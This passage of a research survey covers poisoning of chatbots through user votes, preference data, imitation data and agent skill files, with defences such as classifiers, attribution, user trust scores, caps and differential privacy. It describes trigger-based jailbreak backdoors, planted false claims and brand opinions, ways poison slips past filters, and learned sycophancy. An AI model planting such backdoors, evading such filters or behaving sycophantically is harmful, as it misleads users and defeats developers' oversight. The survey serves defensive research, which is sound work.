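The same gap between choosing and writing appears under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies without a reward model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make models express a negative view of AI after a trigger. The models learned to prefer the planted reply in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. This may be because DPO raises the probability of the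 approved reply relative to that of the rejected one, which doesn't necessarily make the approved reply likely.

When Hilel and colleagues repeated their attack with DPO, they reported much smaller effects, 11% and 5%, although they describe the two methods as comparable. The choice of training method therefore seems to matter a great deal, and commercial developers rarely disclose theirs. The experiments also covered only one model and a handful of planted claims.

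### Whether honest votes dilute the poison

Five times as many ordinary votes reduced the choice of false news only from 85% to 73%. This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that honest users protect the model, because the test was easier for the attacker than real use would be. The ordinary votes concerned unrelated subjects, and Zephyr had already been trained on the same dataset. Hilel and colleagues chose it so that the ordinary votes would change the model as little as possible. On a real service, some people would ask about interest rates, get the false news and press thumbs-down, and their votes would directly counteract the attacker's.

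False claims about obscure subjects would be easier to plant. Hardly any honest users would ask about an animal that doesn't exist, so few of their votes would offset the attacker's, much as clean documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

The 1,000 poisoned votes also made up 9% of all the votes, even in the larger test. An attacker could hardly produce 9% of the conversations on a popular chatbot, but votes are much scarcer. Suppose a service has a million conversations a week and users rate 1% of them. An attacker who adds 1,000 rated conversations then supplies 9% of the votes with about 0.1% of the conversations. On a service with 100 times as many users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many votes to reach the same share, unless the developer trained separately on a small market or a rare language.

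Hilel and colleagues trained the model directly on the votes and did not test a commercial system. Some companies put several steps between the votes and the training. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used thumbs-ups only to help select training examples. They also removed prompts that were very similar to one another, which would probably discard many of an attacker's prompts if they all followed one pattern. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop the attack, and say they contacted the major providers about it.

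Attackers could also poison a model through written corrections. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can teach a model a user's mistake if the model accepts it, so facts the model is sure of are probably better protected. These experiments did not include a deliberate attack of this kind.

### Attackers who could edit the preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023) had earlier studied an attacker with more control in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger, sees two replies to each, and marks the more harmful one as better. The attacker wants a model that is safe in normal use but answers any harmful request that contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding a trigger to some of the prompts in an Anthropic dataset and swapping the labels on the replies.

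With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, a reward model with 7 billion weights picked the safer reply in 43% of test pairs that contained the trigger, down from 73% without poisoning. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger did not fall, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model, the backdoor worked only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, in models with either 7 billion or 13 billion weights. About 3% was enough if the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic, or if the developer ran the reinforcement learning for twice as long. The annotator can't mislabel anything in this second stage, because the reward model does the scoring. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

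They thought 5% was probably impractical for an attacker. Their setup also favored the attacker, because it included no quality checks and used the same prompts in both stages. But they warned that checking feedback would become harder if developers collected it automatically from millions of untrusted chat users.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker insert complete examples, each with a prompt, two replies and a label for the better reply. The planted replies praised or disparaged one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Testing both praise and disparagement of each target on two datasets made 24 cases. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one. The poisoned reward models scored planted replies above the ones people had originally chosen in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons.

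The researchers then had a language model write 32 replies to each prompt, let the reward model pick the best, and trained the language model to imitate it. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases, meaning that at least 10% of the replies contained the planted opinion. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the 12 cases involving praise, at least 95% of the replies praised the target, whatever the question was, so anyone using the model would notice the attack right away.

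The attack relied on planted text in both the imitation data and the preference data. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already gave the wanted reply more than about 5% of the time. Someone who can poison the model only through votes faces the same difficulty, since a reply that never appears can't get a thumbs-up, but they can write prompts that make it appear.

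The compilers of one of their two datasets had turned Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes into preferences. Public votes can therefore influence a model's training without any chatbot being involved, although the researchers in this experiment added finished examples and cast no votes.

### Poison in more than one training stage

Developers usually train a chatbot first by imitation and then with preferences. A single conversation log can supply data for both stages, so an attacker may be able to poison both. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in one stage helps poison in the other, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The planted behaviour was again to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger.

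At the imitation stage, the researchers poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse. Those 90 examples were enough to make it comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced the compliance rate almost to zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

It had not gone completely, because leftover poison from the first stage made an attack on the second stage easier. The smallest model shows this most clearly, with DPO as the second stage:

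| Poisoned refusals (imitation) | Poisoned pairs (DPO) | Harmful requests answered with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The percentages in the last two rows refer to different datasets, although Sanderson and colleagues describe the rows as equal budgets. The 0.5% of refusals amounts to only about 22 examples, so a small amount of poison in the imitation data had a large effect.

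The combination mattered even more when the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning only 5% of the preference data, or only the imitation data, had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. This may also help explain Rando and Tramèr's results, because they also poisoned the imitation data in their main experiments, although they state that the attack does not require it.

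The danger comes mainly from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect, and the one planted later was stronger. An extra stage of clean DPO between imitation and reinforcement learning suppressed the first backdoor enough that poisoned preferences could not restore it.

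These attackers edited the data directly, replacing refusals with harmful answers and swapping preference labels. A chat user would first have to get the model to produce the harmful answers, and nobody has shown that a user can carry out both parts of the attack by voting alone. The researchers left out training in which a program checks the answers, because it contains no human preferences to corrupt.

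### Poisoned feedback that an agent stores as text

Some agents learn from feedback without changing their weights. Instead, they revise a file of written instructions, often called skills, as they gain experience. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one language model attempts tasks and another compares the results with reference answers and suggests edits to the file. The system keeps the edited file if it scores better on separate validation tasks.

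The attackers supplied some of the tasks and their reference answers. A false reference answer works like a false correction, but comes from a dataset instead of a user. In a question-answering test, 30% of the 400 training questions contained a trigger and had the same false answer. In all three runs, the system wrote this pattern down as a rule. The agent then gave the false answer to all 200 new questions with the trigger, and to none of the 200 without it.

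The same attack failed completely on spreadsheet tasks. The model that suggested edits had instructions to write general advice and leave out values specific to one task, so it dropped the exact text the attackers wanted. When the researchers relaxed this instruction, the exact rule appeared among the suggestions, but in two of three runs a limit on the number of edits kept it out of the file. Neither the instruction nor the limit was meant as a defence, and the instruction could also remove legitimate rules.

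Koh and colleagues also examined how a planted rule passes a validation test that contains no poison. On one set of questions, adding the rule alone left the score at 17%, so the system usually had no reason to accept it. Adding a useful edit raised the score to about 37%, with or without the planted rule. The system accepts or rejects each new file as a whole, so it accepted the planted rule along with the useful edit.

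A related attack targets systems that automatically rewrite a model's standing instructions to raise a score. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that an attacker who corrupts the scores can steer such a system towards instructions that make the model more harmful. The attack worked on two quite different rewriting programs.

Text is much easier to repair than weights. In the run where Koh and colleagues deleted the planted rule, the agent no longer gave the false answer to any of the 200 questions, and it still got 174 of 200 ordinary questions right. But the developer has to notice the rule first, and in two of the three runs it was in a part of the file that the regular editing process was not allowed to change.

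### Whether anyone has done this to a commercial model

None of these studies documents a real attack through votes on a commercial language model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which automated accounts reward an agent's permissive replies and punish its refusals until it agrees to a dangerous request. One warning sign it proposes is higher ratings for less safe replies. Honest users can also produce this pattern because, as Han and colleagues found at Meta, they seldom reward refusals.

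The closest real case is in email, where advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far any of them succeeded. A spam filter is also a more direct target than a chatbot, because users' reports label messages as spam or legitimate, whereas votes on a chatbot's replies have to change how the model writes.

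He also describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017 to lower its score. He doesn't mention any model learning from those ratings, but they show that strangers will organise to manipulate a score even when they have no money to gain.

OpenAI did not suggest that anyone had manipulated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A false claim about one product or one obscure illness would be much harder to spot than the flattery was.

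## Choosing which messages and users to learn from

Developers can keep a poisoned message or vote from doing harm by leaving it out of training, but they have to find it among millions of others without also discarding the honest complaints and corrections that make chat logs worth using.

### Reading one message at a time

The most familiar filter is a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates whether a message is abusive or harmful. These classifiers catch insults well but do much worse when the harm depends on the rest of the conversation, as with a breezy reply to someone who has hinted at suicide.

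*Optimus* measured this for two widely used services. OpenAI's moderation tool detected 84% of replies that expressed a prejudiced opinion but only 37% of those that ignored a user's distress. Google's Perspective detected 84% of replies that agreed with something toxic, 51% of the prejudiced ones and 20% of those that ignored distress.

The toxic exchanges a classifier misses can be enough to make a model more toxic. Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model from Meta on 40,000 exchanges, 30% of them toxic. The model then gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages, compared with 9% after training on clean data. When the researchers first removed the exchanges a classifier flagged, the rate fell only to between 28% and 38%, depending on the classifier.

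*Optimus* therefore replaces flagged replies instead of deleting them. A safety-trained model writes a considerate reply to the same message, and the chatbot learns to imitate it. Preference training then teaches the chatbot to rank the new reply above the toxic one. With the best classifier, this cut the rate of toxic replies to 1.2%. Replacement probably works better than deletion because it adds examples of good replies to abuse, which counteract the toxic replies the classifier missed.

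The method tolerated a poor classifier for some kinds of harm but not others. The researchers weakened the classifier on one kind of harm at a time, until it detected only 15% of cases. For prejudice and ignored distress, the chatbot was still about as safe as one trained on clean data. For agreement with toxic messages, the most common kind of harm in that dataset, the chatbot gave toxic replies 46% of the time.

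Replacement also worked against the disguised insults that had weakened the filters of Weeks and colleagues. In a rebuilt version of their attack on DD-BART, the rate of toxic replies to toxic messages was 55% with no defence, 18% with the 2023 filters and 0.6% with replacement. The rate was 17% in a separate test on Llama 2, where attackers tried to trick the model that writes the replacements. Replacement does not help against poisoning with polite messages, such as praise for a product, because the developer can replace only what the classifier flags.

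A reward model judges quality more broadly, so it can reject a reply that is polite but useless. Most of BlenderBot 3x's gains came from training on replies that a reward model had labelled good or bad. But a reward model repeats the errors in the ratings it learned from, as Meta's did when judging proper refusals. It also has no special knowledge of obscure subjects, so it may well give a good score to a fluent description of an invented animal.

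### Comparing a message with the rest of the log

A developer can also check each label against the other labels. Suppose users mark replies as right or wrong. The developer splits the log into five parts, trains a model on four of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the developer has a prediction for every label from a model that wasn't trained on it, and can remove or reverse the labels that don't match the predictions.

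This cross-check catches scattered mistakes and random vandalism, and it needs no trusted data. It misses errors that appear throughout most of the log, such as the gardeners' belief about coffee grounds. It can also miss a coordinated attack on a subject that nobody else discusses, because the model that checks each part learns from the attackers' votes in the other four.

Anomaly detection looks for messages that are unlike the others. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) explain why this can work when the developer has some trusted data. Poisoned messages that closely resemble the trusted data can shift the overall result only a little, and those that would shift it more look different enough for an algorithm to group and remove them. This argument is weaker for backdoors, which barely affect the overall result and may need only a few ordinary-looking examples.

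Honest messages can also be less predictable than poisoned ones. A common test flags text with unusually high perplexity, because some early attacks relied on odd strings of tokens. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared 300 snippets of ordinary people's online writing with 300 snippets of the same length that contained planted text. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded honest writing and kept the poison. The study concerned web pages that agents retrieve, but the same could happen in chat, where users make typing mistakes and attackers can have a language model write their messages.

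### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a particular behavior in a trained model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI research company Goodfire, did this for OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose preference data is public. After preference training, the model obeyed some harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

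The researchers fed the model's new harmful reply and its old refusal back into the earlier version and recorded the internal activity each produced. The difference between the two, averaged over many prompts, gave a vector *b* for the behaviour. For each training pair, they calculated the same kind of difference, *d*, between the approved and rejected replies. They then scored the pair by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

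$$\text{score} = \frac{d\cdot b}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Many of the highest-scoring pairs looked mislabelled, because the approved reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, while a method based on gradients (the direction in which each example pushes the weights) cost $320 and having a language model judge every pair cost $500.

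Twenty language models wrote the replies in that dataset, and removing all replies from the four worst models cut the behaviour by 84%. This worked better than judging examples one by one, although the two methods may have removed different amounts of data.

The same method failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Of the 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that attribution ranked highest did not reduce the behaviour.

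The cause was which models had written the replies. In nearly half the data, a large Qwen model had written every approved reply and a tiny one every rejected reply, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. The trained model learned this difference from the pairs, although each pair looked harmless. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on those pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. A chat log could have a similar flaw if most of its approved replies came from one version of a chatbot and most of its rejected ones from another.

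Ordinary chatbot habits are just as hard to filter out. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and examined seven behaviours that appeared, including a liberal lean and a tendency to tell people that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible. Refusals were the only behaviour for which this worked clearly better than removing examples at random. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the examples did not make the model use such phrases less often.

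The model may have learned these habits before fine-tuning. Training it only on coding problems also produced most of them, and Rosser and Lee take this as a sign that fine-tuning brings out a whole assistant persona that was already there. If so, a developer can't remove one of the persona's traits by deleting the examples that display it.

Their methods did much better when the bad data was narrow and distinct. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 19% of unrelated questions. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

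| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of the bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based attribution | 71% | 12.2% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

So attribution may find a clumsy attacker's examples, but it is a weak defence against drift, which can come from small tendencies spread over the whole log.

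A behaviour can also come from text with no visible connection to it, as when Clarke and colleagues passed on German through lists of numbers. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) had models with a favourite animal write number lists, then trained other models on them. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the best attribution method ranked the lists well, and training on only the lowest-ranked lists made the model name dogs less often than before any training. The ranking was much less useful for elephants. For OLMo 3, it was almost useless when applied to whole examples, except with dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

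All of these experiments start with a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a way to predict, before training, what a preference dataset will teach and which clusters of examples are responsible. This method would suit a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

### SafetyMix and scores for users

Judging a message alone ignores what else the same person wrote. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested how much that information helps. They published their results in August 2022, the month BlenderBot 3 launched.

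Their benchmark, SafetyMix, combines real messages with simulated users, who each supply about ten messages and label them safe or unsafe. The researchers train a small classifier on 200 of these labelled messages and test it on 1,000 others with correct labels. The messages come from a collection of 30,000 written by paid workers, half of which are deliberately hard to judge. In each test, half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and half are trolls of one type.

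Ju and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning the data, all based on the cross-check described above:

- Removal by message drops every message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
- Removal by user drops everything from a user whose labels disagree too often.
- Removal by both drops the worst users, then the remaining messages that disagree.

They also tried a score that combines the two kinds of evidence. For a message *x*, it is

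$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(\text{other messages by that user})$$

where *f* measures how well the user's label matches the prediction, and *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages. If *y* is the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and *p* is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe, then

$$f = yp + (1-y)(1-p)$$

Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives it a 40% chance of being unsafe, so *f* is 0.6. Suppose also that *α* is 0.5 and the developer drops any message that scores below 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.9, this one scores 0.75 and the developer keeps it, but if they average 0.2, it scores 0.40 and the developer drops it. If *α* were 1, the user's other messages would not affect the score.

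The table gives the classifier's error after training on the cleaned data. Guessing would give an error of 50%. "Perfect" means removing exactly the troll data, which is possible only because the researchers created it.

| Trolls in the data | No defence | By message | By user | By both | Combined score | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard: reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
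| Master: the same, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe: mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe: mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight: send only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, removing data by both message and user cut the error from 31% to 12%. Removing data by user alone did less well because it also discarded the correct labels that these trolls gave one time in five. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, twice the error without trolls, because there was less data to learn from.

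Even with no trolls present, most of the filters removed some messages from helpers, the honest users, and made the classifier slightly worse. Against standard trolls, removal by both found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it removed was not troll data.

Against gaslight trolls, every removal method increased the error, from 21% with no defence to between 28% and 38%. Removal by user gave the worst result, although it found 63% of the trolls' examples and removed no one else's. Ju and colleagues suggest that these trolls are hard to defend against partly because there are no correctly labelled examples of such messages from which the classifier could learn that they are unsafe.

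This failure matters because a chat log resembles the gaslight case, in that people who send a chatbot abuse don't label it as abuse. But when the researchers tested the combined score on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, it was better than judging each message alone at finding those that paid workers considered poor. For this test, they replaced *f* with the verdict of an existing safety classifier trained on other data. Trolls in the log could not influence that classifier, which probably explains the better result. The test did not measure whether a chatbot trained on the remaining messages improved.

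SafetyMix is also small and unusually hostile. Each training set came from about 20 users, half of them trolls. The researchers cleaned the data only once and did not study whether errors would build up if a developer repeated the process with each new version of the model.

### Newer defences for ratings

A user-level trust score is easier to calculate when several people rate the same reply. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates which replies are better, scores each rater's reliability against those estimates, and then uses the reliability scores to improve the estimates. Training then gives more weight to comparisons where reliable raters agree.

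The standard way to combine independent votes shows how much such estimates can matter. If a rater is right with probability *r*, the best weight for that person's vote is

$$w = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one vote from the first outweighs five from raters like the second. But chatbot users seldom rate the same reply, so a developer would have to compare ratings of similar replies instead.

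Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify bad raters or bad labels at all. Their defence is for DPO, where an attacker can reverse which of two replies counts as better. They study a simple kind of model that represents each prompt and reply as a list of numbers, *ψ*. In such a model, reversing a label changes that pair's pull on the weights by a fixed amount:

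$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\rVert$$

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two replies to prompt *x*, and *β* is a training setting. The amount depends on how different the replies are, not on which one the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate it before training, even if the labels are corrupt, and drop the *K* pairs where a false label would do the most damage. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

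The researchers tested this on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how much the resulting model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the labels on the most influential pairs, dropping pairs reduced the difference from 0.155 to 0.018, and the gentler version reduced it to 0.064.

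An attacker aiming for a particular outcome was much harder to stop. Against that attack, the researchers also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point. Compared with the penalty alone, dropping pairs reduced the difference by only another 9%, and the gentler version reduced it by 5%.

To use the defence, the developer has to assume an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. The guarantee fails if this limit is too low, and the model loses honest data if it is too high. In tests on three datasets with fewer reversed labels, the defence could do more damage than the attack. It removes the pairs whose replies differ most, and honest preferences may be most informative for those pairs. The main experiments used the simple model on ready-made numerical summaries of text, so they don't show how well the method would protect a chatbot.

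A real attacker might reverse far fewer labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work that manipulated a model and got past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of its preference labels. SAFER breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then uses the safety-related features to find and clean up suspicious preference pairs. A planted fact about an animal or a product may not activate any safety feature, so the method could miss it.

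The defence proposed by Yang and colleagues needs pairs of replies, but a thumbs rating judges only one. The defence therefore doesn't apply directly to the main attack of Hilel and colleagues, which planted false claims through votes on individual replies.

### New accounts and patient attackers

A new user has no history on which to base a trust score. In the formula of Ju and colleagues, *g* has no value for a user with no other messages, so the developer has to choose a default. A generous default lets an attacker use a new account for every message, while a strict one excludes newcomers, whose questions may be the kind the model has been trained on least.

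Looking for groups of accounts partly solves this problem. Shops and streaming services face a similar one when sellers create fake customers to promote a product. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes defences that cluster similar profiles, examine the order of each user's actions, or treat accounts as more suspicious if they interact with the same items as a suspected account. A chatbot developer could likewise compare accounts' sign-up dates and wording, and could hold back a new user's messages until there are enough to judge, since training in batches leaves time for these checks.

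OpenAI and Anthropic unlink chats or feedback from accounts, which can make it harder to select messages by how trustworthy the user is. A developer can still calculate a trust score before unlinking and attach only the score to the message, but then can't easily recalculate it if the account later turns out to be fake.

Attackers can also earn trust by sending honest messages. Suppose their honest messages have *f* = 0.9 and their false ones 0.2, with *α* and the threshold both at 0.5 as before. A false message gets through if at most about one in seven of the account's other messages is false, so the attacker needs roughly six honest messages for every false one. This means more work for the attacker, but not a prohibitive amount, since a language model can write the honest messages.

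The score protects least against false claims on obscure subjects. If the model cannot tell whether a claim about an invented animal is true, *p* is about 0.5 and so is *f*. The score then depends on the user's history, and a patient attacker with an average of 0.9 scores 0.7. Limiting how much any one user can contribute, whatever their score, would help here.

### Honest users whom the filter misreads

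A filter based on agreement with the model tends to preserve the model's errors. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says the museum closes on Mondays, and a visitor standing in the entrance hall on a Monday marks the answer wrong. Here *y* = 1 now means that a user marked the answer wrong. The model gives only a 5% chance that its answer is wrong, so *f* is 0.05. Even if the visitor's other ratings average 0.9, this one scores 0.475, and the filter drops it.

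A patient attacker who falsely marked a correct answer as wrong could get the same score. Lowering *α* to 0.3 would keep the visitor's correction, with a score of 0.645, but it would also keep the attacker's lie. The score can't separate them because it contains no information about the museum. It would be better to send such cases to a human reviewer or check them against the museum's website. Trusted users probably contradict a confident model rarely enough to make this practical, and these contradictions are among the most useful messages in the log.

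Filters can also remove more of some groups' messages than others'. Suppose a tenth of users write in a dialect, and a classifier wrongly flags 30% of their harmless messages and 5% of everyone else's. If the developer deletes only the flagged messages, the dialect's share of the log falls from 10% to about 7.6%.

Removing whole users makes this much worse. Suppose each person writes ten messages and the developer drops anyone with more than 20% flagged. This removes about 62% of the dialect's speakers and 1% of the others, which leaves the dialect with about 4% of the log. With 50 messages each, its share falls below 1%. Having more messages from each user normally makes a trust score more accurate, but here it makes the developer more confident in the same wrong judgment.

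User-level scores work because trolls misbehave repeatedly, but a classifier that repeatedly misreads a dialect could give its honest speakers similar scores. SafetyMix includes no users of this kind, so its results don't show how often this would happen. The uneven detection rates in *Optimus* concern kinds of harm rather than groups of people, but they show that a classifier with a good overall score can still perform poorly on some categories.

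People with minority opinions face the same risk when reliability is judged by agreement. If most raters like long answers, someone who always prefers short ones can look careless. Similarly, a model trained on everyone else's ratings will tend to disagree with the patients' group whose members believe that doctors overlook their illness. Their trust scores will fall each time they raise the subject, whether or not they are right.

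Developers can reduce this bias by running the filter on messages that speakers of different dialects have confirmed are harmless, comparing how often it flags each group's messages, and adjusting the threshold where the rates differ. They can also have people read a random sample of what the filter removed. For opinions, it is safer to score users' reliability only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether code runs, and to leave out disputed questions. An attacker could still gain trust by answering the checkable questions well, then use that trust to influence what the model learns about disputed ones.

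## Limiting what any user or update can change

A patient attacker or an honest but mistaken user can get false messages past a filter. Developers can prepare for this by limiting how much the selected data can change the model.

### Caps on each account

The simplest limit caps how many examples one account can contribute to a training run. If an attack needs *n* examples and each account may contribute *c*, the attacker needs *n*/*c* accounts. An attack that needs 250 examples would require 25 accounts under a cap of ten and 250 under a cap of one.

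The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, in which long documents taught models to write gibberish after a trigger, and it may not hold for chats. In their fine-tuning tests, 50 to 90 examples were enough, which would take five to nine accounts at a cap of ten examples each. The hidden tool use in *SilentCall* became common only from about 1,000 examples, which would take 100 accounts. If an attacker wants to shift the model's general opinions, the poisoned share of the data probably matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

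Caps work only if accounts are hard to get. Developers can make each account more expensive by asking for a phone number or a payment card. If a verified account cost an attacker a hypothetical $2, lowering the cap from ten to one would raise the number of accounts needed from 25 to 250 and the cost of the attack from $50 to $500. That might stop a prankster but not a company. The larger benefit may be that 250 accounts with the same odd interest are easier to notice than 25. But identity checks also turn away people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

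Rate limits, which restrict how much an account can send in a given time, slow an attack down. If the developer trains on a random 1% of conversations, an account needs about 1,000 conversations to get ten into training, which takes 50 days at a limit of 20 a day. Continuous updating is especially vulnerable to attack without such limits. In experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model trained on 200 interactions with one simulated user beat the original in over 95% of comparisons judged by that user's preferences. That model learned from nobody else, so one user would change a shared model much less.

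Caps also discard some useful data, though perhaps not much. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 240,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails and the busiest 5,049. With a cap of ten emails per sender, the model's perplexity on other emails was 19.5. A cap of five raised it only to 19.9, while a cap of two raised it to 23.0.

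Honest users can be as unevenly active as these senders. In the earlier example of ten busy users, capping each user at ten messages would have given everyone equal weight.

### Differential privacy

Even one example can have a large effect on the weights. Differential privacy limits that effect directly. Researchers developed it to hide whether a dataset includes a particular person, which requires training to give nearly the same result with or without that person's data. This also limits how much an attacker can achieve.

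In the user-level version that Chua and colleagues describe, each training step starts with a random group of *m* users. The developer calculates the average change to the weights, Δᵢ, that each user's examples call for. If the change is longer than a limit *S*, the developer shortens it to *S*, which is known as clipping. The developer then adds up the changes, adds random noise and divides by *m*:

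$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2S^2)\right)$$

*w* stands for the weights and *σ* sets the amount of noise. In one step, a single user's data can move the weights by at most *S*/*m*, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to distinguish from chance.

To state the guarantee, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data, and let *M* be the training procedure. Let *E* be any set of models that training might produce, such as all those that recommend an attacker's product. Then

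$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose that, without the attacker, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends the product. With *ε* = 1, one account can raise this chance to at most about 2.7%.

For *k* colluding accounts, *ε* becomes *kε*, and *δ* grows as well. With *ε* = 1, five accounts make the guarantee useless here, because *e*⁵ is about 148 and 148 times 1% is more than 100%. With *ε* = 0.1, 25 accounts could raise the chance to no more than about 12%, but the guarantee would set no limit for 250 accounts. Caps and identity checks are therefore still necessary.

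The guarantee also implies a minimum number of attackers. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, measure how far a poisoned model falls short of the attackers' goal. If *δ* is negligible, reducing this shortfall by a factor of *τ* takes at least

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\tau}{\varepsilon}$$

accounts, whatever the attackers write. With *ε* = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24. Xie and colleagues studied federated learning, in which users' devices calculate the changes and a server combines them, and they tested small image collections and tweets. They also found that too much noise can backfire. It makes the model less sure of its correct answers, so fewer attackers are needed to change them.

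Developers have to apply the guarantee to each person rather than each message. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a guarantee for each rating weakens as one person contributes more ratings. The guarantee also weakens with each update that uses a person's data. In the simplest accounting, a limit of *ε* per monthly update adds up to 12*ε* after twelve updates.

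### What the noise costs

Chua and colleagues' results show how much the noise can harm a model's predictions. With ten emails per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at *ε* = 8 and 35.2 at *ε* = 1. The guarantee at *ε* = 8 is almost worthless against poisoning, since *e*⁸ is about 3,000, yet the noise it required raised perplexity by nearly half. On a collection of book summaries, where the guarantee applied to each book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at *ε* = 1.

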